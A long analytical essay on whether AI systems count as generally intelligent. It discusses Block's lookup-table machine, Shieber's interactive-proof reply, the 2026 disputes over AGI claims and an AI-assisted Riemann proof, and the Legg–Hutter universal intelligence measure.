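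The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine that uses this list is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

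This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and looks brilliant because he copies each one's moves to the other board.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He rules out only one kind of process, the replay of stored answers, and agrees with Chen and colleagues that the process need not be human. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

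Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to handle too many possible texts. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible texts of just 1,000 characters, a bit less than a page. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, and the programmers could cover them with a stock reply such as "Sorry?". But by a common estimate, English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which still leaves around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, texts that someone might plausibly write.

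Block knew that his imagined machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, would not fit into the universe. He put the number of strings in an hour's conversation at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ and replied that he needed only logical possibility. His opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Chen and colleagues infer intelligence as the best explanation of good behaviour, and don't say that the behaviour logically guarantees it. Block's machine doesn't refute that inference, because a machine too large to exist is not a rival explanation of anything a real system has done.

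Some philosophers doubt that Block's lookup-table example works even as a matter of logic. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that if cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a giant table with the same replies, much as a compiler rewrites code to run faster. No programmer would have thought of the puns in advance. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no good reason to deny the same of the converted version, which differs mainly in having a shorter life. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disputes Block's argument, but on the grounds that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, disqualifies it.

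Block also described smaller machines. One combined a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA. Another would calculate the path of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. Block thought that even this machine would only mimic your philosophy without doing any itself. He suggested something similar about a computer that deduced your behaviour from a complete theory of your psychology, though Shieber reports that Block has since said this last claim goes too far. These machines matter more to the present dispute than the big table does, because size alone doesn't rule them out.

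### What a minute of questions rules out

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how long a conversation would have to be to expose it. To answer this, he uses the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the other party unpredictable questions, rather than checking a finished argument, and ends up convinced, with a small and known chance of error.

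A standard example uses two large networks of dots and lines. Peter claims that they have different structures, which Victoria has no practical way of checking herself. She secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its dots so that it looks unfamiliar, and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so he has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Victoria has little reason to doubt his claim, even though she hasn't seen a proof.

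Shieber treats the Turing test similarly. The judge wants to know whether the machine can reply sensibly in general, but can only try it on a sample of possible conversations. Suppose a machine has the general ability if it would do well in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes if it does well in three-quarters of the sample. The chance that a machine without the general ability passes is then at most about 1 in 500 with 100 randomly chosen conversations, and at most about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000.

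The size limit makes this an argument against memorisation. A machine can pass a fixed list of questions by storing only the answers to that list, but to do well in half of *all* possible conversations using stored answers, it needs a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is deliberately generous; later physics suggests about 10¹²⁰. A table of 10²⁰⁰ bits would be enough only for conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if his figure were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, he calculates, a conversation of under five minutes would exceed the available storage.

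In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates that a store of memorised answers as big as the universe could support a test of about 37 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds once he accounts for the time that signals, which can't travel faster than light, take to cross the store and fetch an answer. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could support a test of less than six seconds.

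The argument depends on how the judge chooses questions. Shieber's error rates assume a random sample of everything a judge might say, but real judges don't choose questions at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. A machine with a limited stock of replies would go undetected for far longer with them than with a judge who picked topics at random.

Shieber also points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. This limitation matters a good deal for anyone hoping to do without a jury. Victoria knows that she chose at random and kept her choice secret, but someone who reads the record afterwards doesn't, because she and Peter could have agreed on the choice beforehand. A transcript of a brilliant conversation with a machine is open to the same doubt, since the questioner may have stuck to subjects that the machine handles well.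 So a person can satisfy herself by questioning a system at length, but everyone else has to question it too or trust her.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that anything that passes the Turing test is intelligent. His result rules out a pure lookup table as an alternative to intelligence as the explanation for passing. It doesn't rule out a system that stores a great deal and recombines it cleverly, which is what critics of language models believe those models are.

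### Objections that results can answer

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest asking critics of AGI claims whether their criticism is empirical or prescriptive. An empirical critic says that a system built a certain way won't manage some task, an objection that is refuted if such a system manages it. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also be built the right way to count as AGI, whatever it can do.

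Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mix the two. Their main complaint is that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which good scores on well-known tests don't show. They add that today's models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and need people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes. Models had found correct proofs for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they attribute these mostly to a rapid search through known techniques.

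Doubts that language models could do original mathematics were common in early 2026. A commenter with a background in statistics wrote under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, that there was no reason to expect original proofs from language models because they can only fill in between the examples they have seen. Another commenter quoted a warning from a new paper on the Erdős problems that the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions in it. That was a fair description of the evidence in February, but AI has since settled problems that had defeated specialists for decades. The prediction that language models could not produce original proofs was an empirical claim, and it was false.

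The complaint about long chains of reasoning is also out of date, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Other empirical objections are still open. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research on medical tests in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, and became unstable after small changes to the questions. A correct answer that doesn't depend on the necessary information is a warning sign, and it is little evidence of general intelligence because its likelihood ratio is close to one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar brittleness in tests of whether a model can track another person's false beliefs. It also notes a gap between models' text answers and their actions as agents.

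The legal philosopher Brian Leiter pointed to a subtler shortfall. Researchers have found that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter's explanation is that models learn from written opinions, and judges don't write down all their reasons. A later model could do better, and then this objection would no longer apply too.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence that the same outputs can come from different processes. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often agreed on the rating but reached it differently. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, and said why, while the models tended to give a firm answer even when the uncertainty was noted in the material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour reveals nothing about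 whether the underlying process supports judgement or reliable generalisation.

Their own study supports a milder conclusion. They found the difference by looking at more behaviour, including the confidence and the reasons as well as the final rating, so the outputs were not the same. This is a good argument against relying on test scores alone, but Chen and colleagues could welcome it, since we also revise our opinion of a confident talker after a few more conversations.

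Observing more of a machine's behaviour can also strengthen the case that it is intelligent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether it is useful to describe a model as believing something. They used a model's answers to infer a single degree of belief, then checked whether that number predicted its replies to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. A system that produced plausible sentences with nothing connecting one answer to the next should not show this pattern. The result falls well short of demonstrating general intelligence, but it shows how much behaviour can reveal about what produces it.

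### Objections that no output could answer

On Daily Nous, a reader asked Maudlin whether a machine that worked very differently from us could ever perform so well that he would count it as intelligent on its performance alone. He said no, and the objection that a lookup table would have to be larger than the universe did not change his answer. In his view, the table illustrates the conceptual point that an unintelligent system can give the right outputs, which leaves open how large such a system must be. He thinks language models have settled that question because they are unintelligent systems of a manageable size.

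This last step assumes what is in dispute, because Chen and colleagues say that language models are intelligent. Maudlin can't use them as his example of an unintelligent system that behaves well unless he has some other reason for calling them unintelligent. Without them, his only example is the impossible table. This objection leaves his general position intact, and no further output will change his mind about it.

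Evidence about how the models work might satisfy Maudlin or confirm his doubts, whereas more correct answers would not. A commenter on Leiter Reports who has written on the subject thought the old complaint that models merely fill in between examples was no longer very useful. Researchers can now look for identifiable algorithms inside a network and test whether it uses them by intervening on its parts. People would still have to decide which inner processes count as intelligent. Block could say only that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, and admitted he wished he could say more about what that was.

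Some critics think that even examining a machine's internal workings would not help. The philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, has an argument against thinking machines that predates the *Nature* comment but applies directly to it. He starts from a puzzle due to Saul Kripke. A calculator that has given the right answer to every sum so far has also behaved exactly like a machine that computes a different function, one that matches addition only up to a certain point. Feser holds that no physical fact about the calculator determines which function it computes. We say that it adds because its designers meant it to. A person who adds, he says, is definitely adding. Feser infers that thought cannot be a purely physical process, and so no computer thinks, however good its answers are.

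If Feser is right, the starting probability that a machine thinks is zero, and no output can raise it, whatever its likelihood ratio. But the argument applies to neurons as much as to silicon, and Feser accepts that human thought is therefore not wholly physical either. Readers who can't accept that have reason to doubt one of the premises. The dispute is about the nature of thought in general, so AI research is unlikely to resolve it.

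In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) also traces Chen and colleagues' claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the causal roles they play. Functionalism would help Chen and colleagues, since it allows very different materials to support the same mental states. But their inference requires only that something other than a brain could be intelligent, a possibility Block accepted in the case of Martians even though he doubted functionalism.

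In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to some details of the argument, but more to the question itself. He writes that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people treat such a collection as one thing. AI may therefore have human-level intelligence in one sense and not in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies a similar assumption in the usual picture of AI progress, which places all minds on a single line, with humans at one point along it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come close to agreeing, since they say that general intelligence should be assessed with a scorecard of many dimensions rather than a single yes or no.

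The evidence is still useful despite Magnus's objection, because each new result tells us something about a particular ability. A machine that matched people at every one of these abilities would be generally intelligent in every sense. Until then, a machine can be far better than any mathematician at mathematics but worse than a competent judge at judging, and someone has to decide how much each result counts towards general intelligence.

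## Why do people who see the same results disagree?

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's test results on 3 September 2026, and within a week well-informed people drew opposite conclusions from them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was unconvinced. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Astra had come close to a perfect score on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, at least in one configuration, but the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

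The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to settle the matter by reviewing the literature in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026). It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, then assesses Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. In the Coffee Test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, it must make coffee in a stranger's house. In Nilsson's Employment Test, it must do the jobs that people are paid for. The tests also include newer benchmarks for using computers and older ones for video games, robots and driving.

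The Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Nobody had tried Astra on many of the proposed tests, and for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

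Hardly anyone in the September dispute questioned Astra's scores. People disagreed about what followed from them, partly because they defined AGI differently and partly because the scores were so uneven. Some also suspected others of changing their standards, or of having something to gain from the answer.

### Definitions and uneven ability

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI. The one in its Charter is about economically valuable work, and the other is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the Charter's definition leaves out much of what people value besides economic output, such as care and ethical judgement. She said the other doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools.

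Small changes of wording can have large effects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which experts estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the experts gave even odds by 2116. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected, but their answers still differed by 69 years for two descriptions that sound almost the same.

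Aguilera Briones also used several kinds of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a ladder of capability levels, the psychology of human abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another scorer with newer evidence might reach different verdicts. But the definitions would still measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the verdicts to agree.

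AI's abilities have grown very unevenly, so a system can satisfy one definition of artificial general intelligence years before another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, notes that if AI had instead progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it could have satisfied all the definitions at roughly the same time.

For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. People who think of intelligence mainly as hard reasoning will be more impressed by the FrontierMath score, while those who think of it as what makes a capable colleague will care more about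 the other two.

People also disagree about what a failure implies. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that exceeds human performance on advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. If a person with a mathematics degree couldn't do such a problem, we would start to doubt the degree, because people learn the easy material first and build on it. Someone who expects the same of machines will take the easy failure as a sign that the hard success didn't reflect real ability, while someone who thinks a machine's abilities needn't build on each other will see only a gap that the next model may fill.

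### When a passed test stops counting

Believers often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or changing the criterion after a machine meets it to keep the same verdict. Chen and colleagues object to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and call this a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The accusation is sometimes fair, but people can also learn from a machine's success that a test measured less than they had thought. In both cases, an observer sees a critic say that only an intelligent machine could do something and then, after a machine does it, say that it didn't require intelligence.

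One way to tell whether a critic has good reason to drop a test that a machine has passed is to ask whether the critic has learned anything besides the unwelcome result. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so its victory was direct evidence that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. Even someone who badly wanted Deep Blue to be intelligent would have had to accept that. A critic who drops a test only because a machine has passed it has no such evidence that the test can be passed without general intelligence.

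It also helps if critics commit to criteria in advance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, did this with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. These may be the wrong ten tasks, but Marcus can't easily replace them once a machine has done eight. He referred to the criteria when he responded to Huang, and the AGI Society included them in its comparison.

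The dispute over the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, is a harder case. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in computer code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that must be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, which rules out the AI result.

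De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is older than the Riemann proof. Mathematicians made a similar one in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem. Still, their definition came just after the result it excludes, and the website that published their article introduces it as a "radical new definition", so it is easy to suspect that they chose it to exclude that result. Until recently, anyone who could prove a deep theorem could usually explain it too, so people had little need to ask which ability they admired. The Riemann proof separated the two. It is reasonable to conclude that proving a theorem is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. Refusing to call the result a proof goes further, because it changes what mathematicians already meant by the word.

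People who believe AGI has arrived can shift the standard too, by lowering it. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) tests for shifts in either direction. He imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the researchers who described GPT-3 in 2020, and has no doubt that they would call it AGI. He is probably right about their reaction, which suggests that standards have risen since. But those researchers would be judging from a first demonstration, without the months of use that showed people where the models fail and accounted for part of the rise in standards.

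### Who gains from the answer

Huang's company sells the chips that trained Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more on the way. If buying enough Nvidia chips leads to AGI, customers have a strong reason to buy more. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already made such a declaration once that year. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) argue more generally, in *The Myth of AGI*, that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who say they are building it.

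Companies can have a commercial interest in either declaring AGI or denying that it has arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" not long before his company's president announced the AGI era. Sloan suspects that the industry's reluctance to declare AGI may be strategic, because a goal that is always just ahead justifies a bit more money and electricity. If a company can profit from either claim, we can't use its commercial interest to work out which is true.

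Emotions also contribute to the disagreement. Sloan suggests that critics of the industry may resist the word AGI because using it would feel like conceding defeat. Some of the models' admirers are just as touchy. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used a dismissive nickname for language models as an obvious joke. Many people on social media missed the irony and scolded him for demeaning systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

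Aguilera Briones sensibly argues that a criterion isn't false because its author profits from it, but it is less suitable as a public standard, just as a safety rule is suspect if the firm it regulates wrote it. Anyone who has to adopt a definition should therefore ask who wrote it, who gains, who certifies the result and who may revise it. These questions help with choosing a standard, but they wouldn't end the argument, because academics who don't sell chips, such as Walsh and Chen and colleagues, disagree too.

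### Contested, or only vague?

It is natural to hope that better machines will end the dispute. Whether they can depends on what kind of concept AGI is.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts. Democracy is a standard example. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, without either of them being confused. Calling a country democratic is partly praise, and democracy has several components, so people who give them different weights will apply the word differently. More facts about the country won't settle which weights are right.

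Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's account to AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many components, and new cases keep changing how people use it. The rival parties know that others use the word differently and exploit this in argument. Gallie also required that the parties share an exemplar, an original case that they all accept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human being, since nearly everyone in the debate accepts that people have general intelligence. They disagree about which human features a machine must share. Some care most about the range of tasks, and others about learning from a few examples, acting on one's own initiative or understanding what one says. This is close to the kind of dispute Gallie described. Aguilera Briones predicts only that evidence of capability alone will not settle the disagreement.

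On the rival view, AGI is merely vague near its boundary. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares progress towards it to driving towards a region with no sharp edge. The passengers can agree on the direction for hours, then argue about whether they have arrived, and agree again once they are well inside. An online post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, makes a similar comparison with a trip to New York. Everyone knows what "going to New York" means from far away, and it matters whether the travellers meant the state, the city or a particular theatre only when they get close. The post infers that AGI must be very close because people now argue so much about whether it is here.

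A commenter on the post applied Bayes' rule to this, treating the dispute as evidence that AGI exists. Suppose the probability of AGI is 10 per cent before we take the dispute into account. If a dispute like this one is ten times as likely if AGI exists as if it doesn't, the probability rises to about 53 per cent. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, the probability rises to about 11 per cent. The result depends heavily on this likelihood ratio, which is probably not far above 1, because companies had plenty of reasons to announce AGI whether or not they had it, and each announcement would have started a dispute. Another commenter made the same objection by analogy, saying that Christians' disagreement about what the Second Coming will look like doesn't mean it is upon us.

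Both views predict fierce argument in 2026, so the argument doesn't favour either, but they differ about what comes later. If the concept of AGI is only vague, disagreement should peak while systems cross the boundary and then fade, much as people argue about when dusk ends but not about whether midnight is dark. Even then, people may be unable to date the change. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu 吴, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people looking back would find no turning point. If the concept is essentially contested, the argument will continue, though better systems will change what people argue about.

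Each view probably fits some of the people in the dispute. Walsh's objection is about things Astra can't do, so he would have less to object to in each new model that could do them. Tim Maudlin objects that outputs, however good, don't show intelligence, and no amount of progress will answer that objection. We should therefore expect fewer sceptics as systems improve, and expect those who remain to talk less about failures and more about how the machines work.

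Toner accepts that AGI is a fuzzy concept, and argues that this mattered less when AGI was a distant prospect. Today's systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people said in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while others put it a decade or more away. Toner concludes that expecting to know AGI when we see it "is patently not working".

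Competent observers have seen the same systems and disagreed about whether they are AGI, which is strong evidence against the idea that such observers will all recognise AGI when it arrives. Someone who thinks the boundary is vague could reply that people who disagree about borderline systems may still agree about a clear case, and Toner's evidence doesn't rule that out. But people usually want to recognise AGI so that they can act when it arrives, and by the time the case is beyond doubt it may be too late. Toner would rather people named the milestone they care about, such as AI research that needs no human researchers, or AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips.

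### After the Riemann proof

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues wrote that if a machine made revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperformed leading experts, there would be no reasonable debate about whether it had general intelligence. They required less than this for a machine to count as an AGI. Events in October and November let us test their prediction.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls calling the release "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". Six weeks later he was considering applying that description instead to Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis had been open since 1859, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected AI to need until about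 2035 to prove it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the day after its release by running it through several proof-checking programs.

Many believers skipped AGI and spoke of something stronger. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving, and Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026) reports his warning against "a handover of society to AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He argued that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent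 Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The sceptics were not persuaded. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that Yann LeCun, Wang's former colleague at Meta, joked that an AI which still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. In October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the new system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever trick with no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. After the Riemann proof, he called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but denied that it meant AGI had arrived.

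Marcus argues that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This standard is too high, because no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, with or without help, and we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. The October results also didn't depend on such guidance. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

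Marcus's other argument is better. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus therefore compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, an astonishing feat that didn't carry over to much else, and he notes that he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. But Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests, since both expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer. They disagree about how much of the world allows such checks, and future results can help to settle that.

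There is a strong case that these results meet the first part of Chen and colleagues' two-part condition, revolutionary discovery. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said the Riemann proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it properly. Marcus objected that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but Alpöge's announcement describes one. An older argument by Stepanov proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis with a device that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated this device with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

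People still disagree about how much credit the machine deserves. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) had warned that experts might struggle to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. But the October release makes it difficult to give people most of the credit for everything, and the changes in the field over two months amount to a revolution.

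The second part, consistent superiority over leading experts, is not met. AI may now meet it in much of mathematics, but evidence from other fields suggests it does not meet it there. Astra failed about four in ten of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam and more than half of those in AutomationBench. These scores do not compare Astra directly with experts, and Astra dates from September. But the systems behind the October and November results were unreleased, so outsiders could not test them on work such as tax returns or contract negotiations. Combining one company's proofs with another's self-driving cars would not meet the standard either, because the claim is about a single machine.

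The debate continues, but the prediction has not failed, because only half of its condition has been met. The word "reasonable" would make it hard to refute in any case. If a machine met both parts of the condition and Maudlin still denied that it was intelligent, Chen and colleagues could say that his doubt was no longer reasonable. Maudlin would disagree, and other people would have to judge between them.

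## Can a formula or a fixed test replace the judges?

Chen and colleagues' prediction depends on someone judging what counts as a reasonable doubt. A mathematical formula could avoid that judgment by giving every system a number for its intelligence, so that people with different opinions could still calculate the same number. A fixed test with published scoring rules offers something similar on a smaller scale. Both keep opinion out of the scoring, but people have to write the formula or the test first, and their choices can change a result as much as testing a different machine would.

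### Universal intelligence

The best-known formula comes from Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Most described an individual pursuing goals in surroundings that may be unpredictable. They summed this up by defining intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments.

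Legg and Hutter made this precise with a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. They think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

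The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
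- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, when people are asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, they say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives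 58 next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

An agent that reasons well can still be unlucky. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who points to $10 notes one at a time and hands you each one if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. Someone who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Summing an agent's performance over all environments makes such accidents matter less, because good reasoning leads to better results on average.

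The formula seems to need no judges because it doesn't mention people. It requires no interrogator, shared language or list of human abilities, and the environment gives rewards according to rules. Legg and Hutter also hoped to automate what psychologists call dynamic testing, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and observes whether the person improves. Human testers make this expensive and can bias the result.

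Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make a usable version, the anytime universal intelligence test. According to the AGI Society, it procedurally generates interactive environments and can handle agents of very different levels and speeds.

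### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore needs a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. The program for chess is very short if the machine has a built-in command for chess, but otherwise it has to include the rules.

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Machine 1 needs one bit to describe A and ten bits to describe B, so A has a weight of 2⁻¹ (a half) and B has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ (1/1,024). Machine 2 reverses these weights. One specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in B, another does the opposite, and a generalist earns 0.6 in both.

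| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| B specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.301 | 0.301 |

The two specialists swap first and last place between the machines, although neither has changed. The generalist comes second on both, which is awkward for a measure of general intelligence.

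Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity usually answer this worry with an invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of that program. When predicting a sequence of digits, a poor choice of machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, K is an exponent, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. The nine-bit difference in the example made each weight 512 times larger or smaller, and translators between real programming languages are far longer than nine bits.

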